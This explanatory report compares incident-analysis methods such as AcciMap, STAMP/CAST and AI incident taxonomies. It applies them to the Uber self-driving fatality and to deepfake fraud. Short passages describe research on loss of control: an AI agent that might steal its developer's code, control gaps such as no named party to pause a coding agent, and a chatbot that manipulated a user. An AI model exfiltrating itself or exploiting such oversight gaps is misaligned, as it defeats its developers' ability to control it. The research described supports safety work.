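Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, Uber would be the developer and deployer, and Herzberg would be the harmed party. The two states and the planners would have no place in the record.

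The AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events. One chain concerns the car's failure to brake. The Volvo came with a collision-avoidance system that included automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers disabled it during automated driving because it could react to false obstacles and make the ride erratic. The engineers were working on a road-test programme that Uber's managers had set up while competing to have the first fully automated car. The top of the diagram shows the absence of ISO and SAE standards for designing and testing automated vehicles, which Stanton argues left Uber without technical guidance.

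The lower part of this chain is well supported. The NTSB also found that Uber had removed a safeguard by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. The link to the missing standards is weaker. It passes HPOG's test only if a standard would probably have stopped the engineers from disabling the brakes or made them install something equally good. Uber might have ignored a voluntary standard, because it had already refused to get a permit that California's regulators considered compulsory.

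The permit dispute belongs to another chain, which starts with the operator's late reaction and ends with two state governments. The operator worked alone on eight-hour shifts and had to watch the road, judge how the car was performing and record events on a tablet. The Tempe police alleged that she was also streaming a television programme. She denied this, but the NTSB later reported that her phone records confirmed it. Uber had designed the job for its test programme in Arizona, where it had moved testing after California's regulators revoked its cars' registrations. Arizona's governor had encouraged the move, perhaps because he expected economic growth.

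The NTSB's findings also support the bottom of this chain, since its investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The link between the two states seems to pass the test too, because Uber would probably have stayed in California if it had kept its registrations. The Californian regulators' decision appears on the diagram because it helped bring the tests to Tempe. This doesn't imply that they did anything wrong, as they were enforcing a safety rule.

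How much their decision matters depends on how the analyst defined the outcome in the first step. The decision clearly contributed if the outcome is Herzberg's death in Tempe, but its contribution is doubtful if the outcome is any death during Uber's road tests, because the same car with the same software could have killed someone in California.

### What the final report changed

Stanton had to rely on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage. As a result, some factors in the AcciMap turned out to be wrong or incomplete, which affected the recommendations.

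In the AcciMap, the car failed to brake because engineers had decided to disable Volvo's system. In Stanton's account, the car's computer requested emergency braking and therefore got no response. The final report shows that Uber's software delayed braking for one second and then braked only gently. The AcciMap has no box for either design choice. Stanton's recommendations include leaving the built-in safety systems on, which would have restored a useful safeguard but left the one-second delay in Uber's software.

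Stanton says there was no roadway lighting where Herzberg crossed, and recommends that the city's planners improve it. But the NTSB counted six light poles near the crash site, and the police found five of them working. Stanton's other advice to the planners has better support, because the median had a brick-paved area that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

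The procedure wouldn't have caught these mistakes because HPOG's test only concerns whether one factor led to another. An arrow from "unlit road" to "driver sees pedestrian late" would pass, but establishing whether the road was unlit requires evidence from the site.

### Eight methods applied to one crash

Stanton's two diagrams were part of a larger comparison. The RAC Foundation was leading a government-funded trial of new ways to investigate road crashes and wanted advice on which method to use. Its call for proposals specified four methods, including AcciMap, and the researchers added four more. They applied all eight to the Uber crash:

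- AcciMap links contributing factors across levels of society.
- Bow-Tie puts an event's possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with safeguards in between.
- EAST-BL looks for breakdowns in networks of tasks, people and information.
- Fault tree analysis works back from an event through combinations of failures.
- FRAM examines how ordinary variations in performance combine.
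- HFACS sorts human and organisational failures into fixed categories.
- STAMP-CAST looks for inadequate control.
- STEP sets out each party's actions on a timeline.

The researchers then judged the methods on four sets of criteria. The systemic criteria were Rasmussen's six levels. The theoretical criteria were his seven principles about how accidents happen: they involve several factors, several parties, interactions between factors, poor integration between levels, poor communication and feedback, gradual migration from safe to unsafe working, and triggering events. The methodological criteria included evidence of reliability (whether different analysts get the same results) and validity (whether the results are right). The practical criteria included ease of use, training and time. The table shows some of the results.

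| Method | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) | Evidence of reliability | Ease of use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | Low |
| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | N/A | Medium | Medium |
| EAST-BL | 5 | 5 | N/A | Medium | Medium |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 | N/A | Low | High |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | High | Medium |
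| STAMP-CAST | 6 | 5 | N/A | Low | High |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | N/A | High | Medium |

"N/A" officially stands for "not applicable", but Stanton and colleagues explain in their discussion that most of the methods have little or no published evidence on reliability and validity. The entry is therefore better read as missing evidence than as a bad result.

The researchers recommended AcciMap together with the Actor Map. Of the four sets of criteria, AcciMap came first on two, tied with STAMP-CAST on levels, and tied with fault trees on the methodological criteria. It was the only method to get the top rating for how easily a reader can trace influences through the system. It also needs little training and no tools beyond pen and paper, which suited a project that would be training new analysts.

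Migration is the one principle that AcciMap doesn't cover, and this omission matters in the Uber crash. Uber put two operators in each car until October 2017. The NTSB found that a new tablet interface had made monitoring simpler, but that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. This resembles the drift that Rasmussen describes. The AcciMap has a box for eight-hour shifts with one driver, but it doesn't show that there used to be two. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding diagrams of feedback loops to show such changes.

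Stanton lists other weaknesses. AcciMap has no standard categories for factors, so the results depend on the analyst's judgement and are hard to combine across accidents. It records decisions better than the reasons behind them. The analyst also chooses the parties for the Actor Map, though Stanton and colleagues say an existing set of road-safety parties for five countries could be a starting point.

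### One team's judgement

The comparison is weaker evidence for AcciMap than the table suggests. Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and Stanton admits that AcciMap's good results on the seven principles are perhaps unsurprising. A researcher who prioritized evidence of reliability and validity would have chosen fault trees, which received the highest rating for both.

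The assessors were three experienced human-factors researchers, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker. Their practical ratings drew on having carried out the analyses themselves, as they explain in the journal paper. "Easy to use" therefore means easy for specialists with 17 to 32 years in the field, and a police officer or database editor might not find the same method easy. The assessors don't report how far they agreed with one another. Stanton had co-created EAST-BL, but it did poorly on several criteria, so there is no obvious sign that he favoured it. Salmon had already helped to build an incident-reporting system around AcciMap.

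Stanton and colleagues note that earlier comparisons in outdoor education, defence, rail and road freight also favoured AcciMap. These results give AcciMap some support, but members of their own team led the outdoor education and defence studies, and most of the earlier comparisons covered only two or three methods. Other researchers have since tested AcciMap's reliability more directly.

For AI incidents, the choice of case is a more serious limitation. The public knew which company was testing the car, and a federal agency was already investigating, so the ratings don't show how any of the eight methods performs when the tool maker or deployer is unidentified. STAMP-CAST requires a lot of time and expertise, which might be worthwhile in such a case or might be wasted for lack of information.

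### Macrae's 24 sources of risk

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, returned to the crash with much better evidence. He collected 48 reports, including the NTSB's investigation files, Uber's own documents and detailed news stories with interviews of current and former staff. He labelled every relevant aspect of the event, compared the labels and grouped them into broader concepts, repeating these steps until the concepts accounted for the main patterns of failure. He sorted the results into five areas: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, count 24 sources of risk in his analysis.

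Macrae's aim was a general framework for failures of autonomous systems, so he produced themes, whereas an AcciMap shows a chain of causes for one event. But his summary of the crash contains many facts that would fill gaps in Stanton's diagram:

- Uber had no safety management system, no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for the safety of its tests.
- Engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests.
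- Operators and other staff could not halt testing if they had a safety concern.
- According to press reports, some drivers felt under pressure to cover as many miles as possible.

These facts extend the chain of causes behind the operator's inattention further into the company. Stanton's AcciMap shows how Uber organised the shifts. Macrae's material suggests why nobody corrected the arrangement, which matters more for preventing another crash.

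Richards and colleagues call the Uber case unusual, because most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no public investigation report of this kind. Someone using Macrae's method on a typical deepfake fraud would have a few news articles, probably repeating one another, and would probably find far fewer than 24 sources of risk. A short list would mostly reflect the lack of evidence and wouldn't mean that the system behind the fraud was safer.

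### Which factors needed a name

To see what the investigation and Uber's name each contributed, suppose the same car had killed Herzberg, but the operator had fled and nobody had ever found out who was testing the car. The table lists some of the main factors, how analysts learned of them, and what would have been left in this hypothetical case.

| Factor | Source of the information | What an analyst could draw if the tester were unidentified |
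|---|---|---|
| The paving on the median looked like a path | Inspection of the site | The same factor |
| Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for tests | Public laws and policies | The same factor, once it was clear that the car was automated |
| Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Official investigation and Uber | "Factory-fitted braking did not prevent the collision", with the reason unknown |
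| Uber's software delayed braking by one second | Uber's data and explanations to the NTSB | Probably nothing, unless investigators could read the car's computers |
| The operator worked alone and was looking down | In-car video, phone records and company documents | At most, that nobody in the car reacted in time |
| Uber moved its tests after a dispute with California | News reports and regulators' decisions | Nothing |

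Knowing which company was involved was enough to uncover some factors, but others required access to its evidence. Because journalists knew the company was Uber, they could report its dispute with California without its cooperation. Finding the one-second delay required access to Uber's data, and the delay is missing from Stanton's AcciMap even though he knew from the start that the car was Uber's.

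Individuals' names contributed much less. "Uber engineers" is a single entry on the Actor Map, and an analyst can trace the chain about braking without knowing which engineer made the decision. Similarly, an analyst studying a fraud operation may not need to know who wrote the script for a fake advertisement, but does need some evidence of how the operation produced and placed it.

Many of the recommendations could also have been made without identifying Uber. Stanton and colleagues list 21, and 12 of these are for standards bodies, governments, regulators or city planners, who would be the same whoever was testing the car. The other nine are for Uber, its technical managers and its drivers, but some of these, such as putting two people in each test car, would be sensible for any company testing such cars. The NTSB made six recommendations, and only one was for Uber. The others went to the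 federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle authorities.

Without the name of the company involved, the arrows on an AcciMap are harder to draw than the factors. Anyone could have established in 2018 that Arizona had no proper approval process for testing automated cars. To draw an arrow from this to Herzberg's death, an analyst must show that such a process would probably have prevented it. The NTSB could argue this because its investigators had found that Uber had no effective measures against inattentive operators. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with this problem. If the tester had been unidentified, the missing approval process would still belong on the diagram as a condition at the time of the crash. The arrow from it to the death would have been a guess, because the tester might have been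 a careful company that would have passed any review.

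## STAMP and CAST: explaining a loss by missing control

An analyst using STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) starts with the limits the system should have stayed within and asks why nothing kept it there, rather than working outwards from the harm to the decisions and conditions that led to it, as in an AcciMap. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced STAMP in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP to a past accident.

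### Accidents in which no part fails

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, often starting with a broken part or an operator's mistake. In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson describes two runway accidents that do not fit this explanation well. In Warsaw, an Airbus A320 hydroplaned on landing, and its software did not register that it was on the ground, so it blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing. Its designers had intended it to block them in flight. The plane ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so gently in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate, and again the reversers did not open. The pilots believed the reversers were opening as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This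 drove the plane forwards into a highway embankment.

The equipment in these accidents worked roughly as its designers had specified. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) explains that STAMP treats safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how the parts interact. An accident can happen even when every part works, and not every failure causes one.

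The model has a small vocabulary:

- A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough.
- A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behaviour that keeps it out of a hazardous state.
- A controller is a person, organisation or device that can enforce constraints on something else, called the controlled process.
- A control action is what the controller does to the process, such as giving an order or refusing permission.
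- Feedback is the information the controller receives about the state of the process.
- A process model is the controller's picture of the process, including its current state and how it will respond.

The Moscow pilots wrongly believed that the reversers were opening, so their process model did not match the state of the aircraft. Leveson considers such mismatches a common reason for unsafe decisions by both people and software.

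Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and people's own interests, as well as valves and direct orders. In an advertising fraud, a bank's payment checks and a platform's fear of being fined are therefore both forms of control.

### A platform's advertisement review as a control loop

Suppose a platform's reviewers, helped by software, check each advertisement before it runs. The loss to explain is the money viewers send to fraudsters. The hazard is that the platform is showing an advertisement with a faked endorsement. This will lead to a loss if someone with savings believes the advertisement, but every viewer might ignore it.

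Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the platform must not show advertisements with faked endorsements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) derives constraints this way and adds others for when the system has already entered the hazardous state. Here, an added constraint would be that if such an advertisement is running, the platform must remove it before anyone pays.

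The review team is the controller, and the flow of advertisements to viewers is the process it controls. Its control actions include approving or rejecting an advertisement, demanding proof of the advertiser's identity and suspending an account. Feedback comes from viewers' reports, complaints by the person depicted and repeat visits to the linked web page. The team's process model covers who the advertiser is, what the advertisement shows and where the link leads. A model that was right at approval can be wrong an hour later if the advertiser replaces the linked page. The reviewers have no reason to act unless someone visits the page again.

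According to Wong and Pawlicki, an effective controller needs a suitable goal, the ability to change the process, a good enough model of it and a way to find out its current state. A review team can lack any one of these and still appear active. For example, its managers may judge it only on speed, or it may be able to reject individual advertisements but not suspend the account that keeps submitting them.

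In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, a worked example of the method, Leveson lists four ways in which control can be unsafe. All of them could occur in the review of advertisements:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller takes an action that leads to a hazard | A reviewer approves the fraudulent advertisement |
| The controller doesn't take a necessary action | Nobody suspends the account after a victim reports it |
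| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The advertisement starts running before the review is complete |
| The controller continues an action for too long or stops too soon | Extra checks on new advertisers end after a week, and the fraudster waits them out |

The review team is itself part of a process that managers control through budgets, rules and targets. Company executives and regulators are above those managers. STAMP analysts call this arrangement a control structure, and draw it with control actions going down and feedback coming up. Influence can therefore run in a circle. Wong and Pawlicki describe a clinic where staff act unsafely because of a flawed procedure, which managers haven't corrected because staff under-report such problems. Similarly, a platform's managers may keep weak rules because few victims report the advertisements that the rules let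 through.

Leveson's control structures also cover more of a product's history than Rasmussen's model of society, which she points out included only operations and treated engineering and manufacturing as inputs. STAMP has one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. Manufacturers should tell customers what conditions they assumed when judging the product safe, and customers should report back on how it performs. In an AI fraud, the model supplier and tool maker belong mainly to the development hierarchy, while the fraud operation and the platform belong to the operating one. When people can download a model's weights, the supplier doesn't get most of the feedback on how the model performs.

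### The five steps of CAST

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* sets out the full procedure. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a page that carries Joel Parker Henderson's summary of the handbook, divides it into five steps:

1. Assemble basic information. The analyst defines the system and its boundary, describes the loss and the hazard behind it, and works out which constraints would have prevented the hazard. The analyst then describes the events without drawing conclusions, and examines the equipment and physical safeguards.
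2. Model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. Analyse each component of the structure, to establish what it contributed to the loss and why the people involved thought they were doing the right thing.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. These include poor communication between controllers, weak systems for collecting safety information, economic pressure, workplace culture and changes over time.
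5. Recommend changes, assign responsibility for making them, and set up feedback to find out whether they work.

The boundary drawn in the first step affects the rest of the analysis. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, advises drawing it around the conditions over which the system's designers have some control. A platform's safety team might therefore place video generators outside the boundary, since it can't change them. A legislator could place them inside, because a law could impose duties on their makers. Both analyses would be valid, but they would identify different missing controls for the same fraud.

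For the second step, an analyst needs a list of parties. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* describes a road-crash study whose researchers took their list from an existing Actor Map of Bangladesh. They drew control actions as solid downward arrows and feedback as dashed upward arrows. A general map of the parties in online advertising could supply the list for a fraud, because the analyst can draw most of the positions before anyone knows who held them.

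In the Moerdijk analysis, Leveson starts at the bottom of the structure, with the physical process in which the loss occurred, and moves up one controller at a time. In a fraud, the nearest equivalent to that process is the sequence in which a viewer sees an advertisement, opens a page and sends money. CAST doesn't depend on machinery. Braden Brower used it in a 2025 master's thesis on suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of a US aircraft carrier, listed by MIT PSAS, a research partnership on systems approaches to safety. He found flaws in how the Navy controlled the risks, which included heavy workloads and poor living conditions.

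An analysis that starts with the viewer also has to look beyond the viewer, because Leveson regards human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. An analyst who concluded that a pensioner was too trusting would then have to ask why the advertisement looked credible, what warnings the pensioner received and whether the bank could have delayed the payment.

### Questions for each controller

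Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record about every component in the structure: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the reasons for them in the surrounding context and the flaws in its process model. For the platform's review team, the questions might be:

- What was the team supposed to prevent, and who had given it this responsibility?
- Did it approve the advertisement, fail to remove it or act too late?
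- What did the reviewers believe about the advertiser, and what information led them to believe it?
- How many advertisements did each reviewer have to check, and did their managers reward speed or accuracy?

The last question concerns context, such as conflicting goals, unwritten rules, pressure to produce and information that exists but is hard to see. Leveson wants analysts to explain behaviour through context because accidents look avoidable in hindsight. The handbook summary on Ecosyste.ms treats phrases such as "should have" and "if only" as warning signs. CAST analysts therefore avoid assigning blame but still identify what each party did.

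### What happens to a question nobody can answer

Three of the five steps in the summary end with the analyst writing down questions to answer later. These steps are assembling the basic facts, studying each component and looking at the structure as a whole. In an official investigation, investigators use the questions to decide whom to interview next and which records to request.

Leveson based her CAST analysis of the explosion and fire at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands on 3 June 2014 on the Dutch Safety Board's completed report. She could no longer obtain much of the information that CAST requires, so where it was missing she inserted the questions that investigators would have asked if they had been using the method. She describes identifying such questions as one of the important tasks of accident analysis.

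Recording an unanswered question is safer than following HPOG's advice for AcciMaps, which is to fill gaps until each chain of causes is unbroken. The question makes the gap visible without committing the analyst to a cause, and a later investigator can see what to look for. But an unanswered question isn't a finding, and the method has no obvious limit on how many an analysis can contain and still be useful. If nobody identified the tool maker, the deployer or the advertiser in a fraud, the analysis could consist mainly of questions.

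The Moerdijk analysis also contains a small example of an unidentified upstream party. A predecessor of Shell Projects and Technology had designed the plant in 1996. Leveson didn't know the predecessor's name, so she used the current company's name throughout. This did no obvious harm, because the design function mattered more than the organisation's name at the time. The case was also easy because there was a known successor and a detailed official report, both of which may be missing when the upstream party is the anonymous maker of a face-swapping tool.

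### Finding a missing control without finding the controller

Analysts can use CAST even when some parties are unidentified, because they derive its constraints from the hazard. Suppose that a fraudster used an unidentified online tool to make a fake video of a celebrity endorsing an investment. An analyst might set the constraint that nobody should be able to make a realistic video of a living person endorsing an investment without that person's consent. Because the video exists, the analyst can conclude that nothing enforced the constraint, even without knowing who made the tool.

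Concluding that the tool had no consent check would be a further step. The tool may have had a check that the fraudster evaded with a forged form, or the fraudster may have run a downloaded model that never passed through a company's checks. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs evidence about the tool, such as a copy of it or a record of its use.

Deciding who should have provided the check is a further step. The responsibility might come from a law, a contract or a company's published promises. If none of these applies, nobody had that responsibility. This finding can be more useful than a name, because a legislator could assign the responsibility to every maker of such tools, including those not yet identified.

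Carlucci and colleagues use similar reasoning on AI companies. They studied a generic company that uses an AI agent to write code internally, and reconstructed its safeguards from published safety frameworks, laws and other documents. One of their methods was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of CAST for examining a system from an early description of how it should work. In a first pass, they looked for gaps in the described controls. They found about 50, including four control actions with no named party to carry them out:

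- looking after the policy on who may access what
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

They also found a named party that could expand the use of an AI system, but none that could reduce it. Some safeguards, such as the list of commands the AI may run, had a party to enforce them but no stated author for the rules. If nobody looks after the rules, a series of small changes could weaken the safeguard, even though each looks harmless to its reviewer.

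A company may well have somebody in charge of pausing its AI and not say so publicly, so Carlucci and colleagues don't conclude that these parties are missing in practice. In a second pass, they compared their requirements with other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They turned each unknown into a request for the company to disclose something specific. An analyst could apply the same three verdicts to a fraud. The requirement that the platform check the advertiser's identity might be unknown at first, evidenced if the platform produced the documents it had checked, and violated if a court found that it had accepted the advertiser without any documents.

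Missing controls are easy to list, however, which weakens the method. According to Leveson, the root cause of every accident in STAMP is a control structure that was inadequate to prevent it. Since this is true of every loss, it is informative only when the analyst says which control was inadequate, in what way and at what point. Otherwise, an analyst could blame a fraud on the absence of almost any imaginable rule, including a ban on all advertising.

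CAST also doesn't remove the uncertainty in the arrows of an AcciMap. For example, an identity check might not have stopped the fraud if the fraudster had a stolen passport. In CAST, this problem arises mostly in the final step, when the analyst decides which changes to recommend.

### Where outsiders run out of evidence

The hardest questions in CAST concern why a decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it. Data from Uber's car would have shown the one-second delay in braking, but investigators needed the company to explain it. If a deepfake tool has no consent check, its maker may have rejected the idea, postponed it to save money or never thought of it, and each explanation would call for a different recommendation.

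Leveson also assumes that, with few exceptions, people don't do things they expect to cause an accident. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, and for the reviewers, bank staff and engineers whose decisions made the fraud easier, but not for the fraudster, who is a controller trying to cause the loss.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) relied heavily on inside access when they applied a related method to AI in *From Silos to Systems*. They analysed a system to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one to control insulin doses, and a group of image generators used for storyboarding. They chose these cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams, and they describe access to design decisions as essential. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

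The image generators are the most relevant case for an unidentified tool maker because Rismani and colleagues studied this type of model in general, not a specific product. The lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, drawing on experts in developing such models. An analyst of a fraud could likewise ask makers of similar video tools how they decide on consent checks. Their answers would suggest plausible reasons for the unidentified maker's decision but couldn't establish the actual reason. People who agree to an interview may also be more careful than the maker of a tool that fraudsters favour.

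### STPA and its use on AI

Rismani and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding ways that losses could happen, whereas CAST is for explaining one loss that has happened. An STPA analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, works out how each control action could be unsafe and develops scenarios that would lead to the unsafe action. If a system already has an STPA, a CAST analyst can check whether it included the scenario that occurred. When nobody can reach the tool maker, STPA scenarios could also serve as possible explanations, provided the analyst labels them as such.

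Dobbe did much to introduce these ideas to people working on AI. He draws seven lessons from Leveson's work, the first being that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system. One of his examples is the 2016 Florida crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and that the system wasn't built to recognise a crossing truck. Dobbe notes that these findings don't directly identify the missing constraints but suggest some. For instance, Tesla could restrict the system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

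Dobbe's other main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. He applies the four conditions of control and finds that the system met few of them properly. Officials acted on its output, but it used illegitimate inputs, took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family and had no adequate safeguards. This is a convincing sketch of inadequate control, though much shorter than a CAST analysis. The parties were public bodies that courts and regulators could examine.

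Later work has concentrated on STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that leading AI companies identify hazards through workshops and expert discussion, without describing any systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that might steal its developer's code and found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. The paper also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the engineers were examining their own company's service, with full access to it.

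In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) built a table of possible causes of loss of control, for use by people who run systems containing AI. They looked for characteristics of AI that could cause control to fail in each part of the control loop: the controller's decision rules and process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and delays. They tried the table on the example of an intelligence agency using AI agents to monitor chats.

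The table covers a simple control loop during operation. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't fully addressed systems with several AI agents or those without a single controller. A deepfake fraud has no single controller, since the model supplier, tool maker, platform and bank each control only their own part. The table could therefore help an analyst examine a platform's automated moderation, but would be less help in explaining how the parties' controls failed to work together.

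Analysts seem to have rarely applied CAST to AI incidents. One exception is the Uber crash, which Stanton and colleagues analysed with STAMP-CAST and seven other methods. The earlier work on AI safety that Mylius cites as a precedent concerns STPA. Most of the evidence on STAMP and AI therefore comes from imagined or generic losses, or from systems whose developers cooperated. It shows that analysts can draw control structures for AI and derive plausible hazards from them, but we can infer much less from it about whether they can explain a real loss from a handful of news articles.

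### The risk of trusting the diagram

A detailed control structure can give a false impression of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a common measure of model performance, draws on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to describe a wider "illusion of control". This illusion arises when organisations accept assurances that failures are unlikely while knowledge of the risks is scattered among different teams. The paper also warns that staff can come to perform risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. Its examples of unvalidated "risk-reduction rituals" in AI are audits and documentation that focus on the model.

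Kroll and colleagues rely on Leveson's work and want AI developers to adopt a systems approach, but their criticism could apply to a control diagram as easily as to a model audit. A company could draw a detailed diagram, show it to a regulator and leave its review team understaffed. The diagram would show that somebody was responsible for removing fraudulent advertisements, but not whether that person had time to do it.

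Carlucci and colleagues suggest a practical answer, although they weren't replying to this criticism. They recommend combining hazard analysis with continuing checks on whether controls still work, because delays can make a valid control useless and everyday shortcuts can gradually weaken a safeguard. The feedback required by CAST's final step has a similar purpose. Carlucci and colleagues also present their analysis as one defensible application of the methods, and say that other analysts would plausibly draw different structures.

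An outside analyst of a fraud usually lacks the access those checks require, and may have to draw the platform's part of the structure from its published advertising policies. These describe the controls the company intended to have, but CAST requires the structure as it was at the time of the loss. If the company's policy is to verify every advertiser, the verification arrow belongs on the diagram as an intended control, and whether anyone verified this advertiser is still unknown.

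## Causal classifications built for AI incidents

An analyst using AcciMap or CAST builds an explanation for a single event. In a causal classification, a coder instead chooses the causes that fit an incident from a list with entries such as "hallucination" and "malicious use". A coder can do this for hundreds of incidents using little more than news reports, usually without knowing who was involved.

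### Inferring a cause from similar incidents

Outsiders don't know the exact causes of most AI incidents. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a taxonomy for these cases, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), designed for the AI Incident Database. Annotators record what the AI system was for, how it was built and which technical faults led to the harm, and they can add new categories as they go.

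The system's purpose is nearly always clear from the reports, so annotators start there and work towards the cause:

1. Record the system's goal, such as translation.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, and note the methods those systems used.
3. Gather what experts know about such systems.
4. Infer the likely methods of this system.
5. Retrieve earlier incidents involving the same methods.
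6. Infer the likely causes from the reports, the causes of the earlier incidents and expert knowledge.

Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are only fairly confident. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning.

An annotator can follow these steps without knowing who made the system. For a face-swapping tool whose maker is unidentified, the annotator can still record the tool's goal and infer "potential" methods from similar tools. But "potential" labels describe what such tools are usually like, and this one may be different. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Incidents had an average of 3.78 failure causes each, so the result may be closer to a list of candidate causes than a diagnosis.

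Guesses can also reinforce each other. If annotators guess that skewed training data caused several translation failures, the next annotator will see that cause often and have more reason to choose it. The "potential" labels show which precedents are guesses, but the published workflow has no instruction to give them less weight.

The categories are also broad. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a case in which annotators attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With more information, investigators might have found a more specific cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

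### Coding the nearest cause

GMF covers only technical causes, so it suits a mistranslation better than a deepfake fraud, where the tool did what its user wanted. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider list. It codes 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by who was harmed, how, and through which of 14 "sociotechnical failure modes". These are ways in which a system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it cause harm, and they are grouped by stage. An incident can have several failure modes, so it may appear in more than one row of the table.

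| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Malicious use appears in 40% of the incidents. A coder can assign this code without knowing who the fraudster was, because a report of a scam is enough to establish intent. However, Li and colleagues define a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm. In a deepfake fraud, that issue is the fraudster's act. A platform's failure to check the advertiser is less proximal, so it will probably get no code.

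Coders could also enter "failure of safety guardrails" for the tool, but only if a report showed that the tool had guardrails. They did so in 13 incidents. The true number may be higher. Li and colleagues warn that problems in design and development may be under-reported, partly because companies have little incentive to publicise them. Reporters also can't ask the tool maker about such problems when the maker is unidentified.

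Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often couldn't infer causal relationships from the available information. Sometimes the harm was uncertain too. For example, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident on the worst-case assumption that the decision was wrong.

They also conjecture that most websites offering fake nude images use open-source models, because the software was built on one in the incidents where they knew what it was. That is plausible, but the tools that reporters identified may not be typical. For example, a service that relied on a company's closed model would have a strong reason to hide it.

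### When two codes occur together

Recording a harm and a failure for the same incident does not show that one caused the other. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) codes 1,331 incidents involving children and counts "harm-to-failure pathways". Despite the name, a pathway means only that a harm and a failure mode appear on the same incident, and the paper explicitly says that it doesn't assert a causal mechanism.

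One of their failure modes is overreliance or misleading human-like design, as when a chatbot presents itself as a friend. This was the primary failure mode in 146 incidents, of which 49 (34%) involved psychological harm to a child. This overlap does not show that the design caused the harm, because about as many cases would be expected if the two codes were unrelated. Psychological harm also accounts for 34% of all the incidents with a coded harm to an individual (409 of 1,219).

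This doesn't prove that human-like design is harmless. Inconsistent coding can hide a real association, and the coders agreed only moderately on failure modes. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, and Jiao and colleagues treat all findings about failure modes as provisional.

Even a strong association could arise for other reasons, such as both codes coming from the same fact. In 2023, for instance, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The coders recorded the harm as sexualization and the failure as malicious use, but both labels describe what the pupils did. Reporters may also be more likely to cover incidents that combine certain features, which would make those features seem connected.

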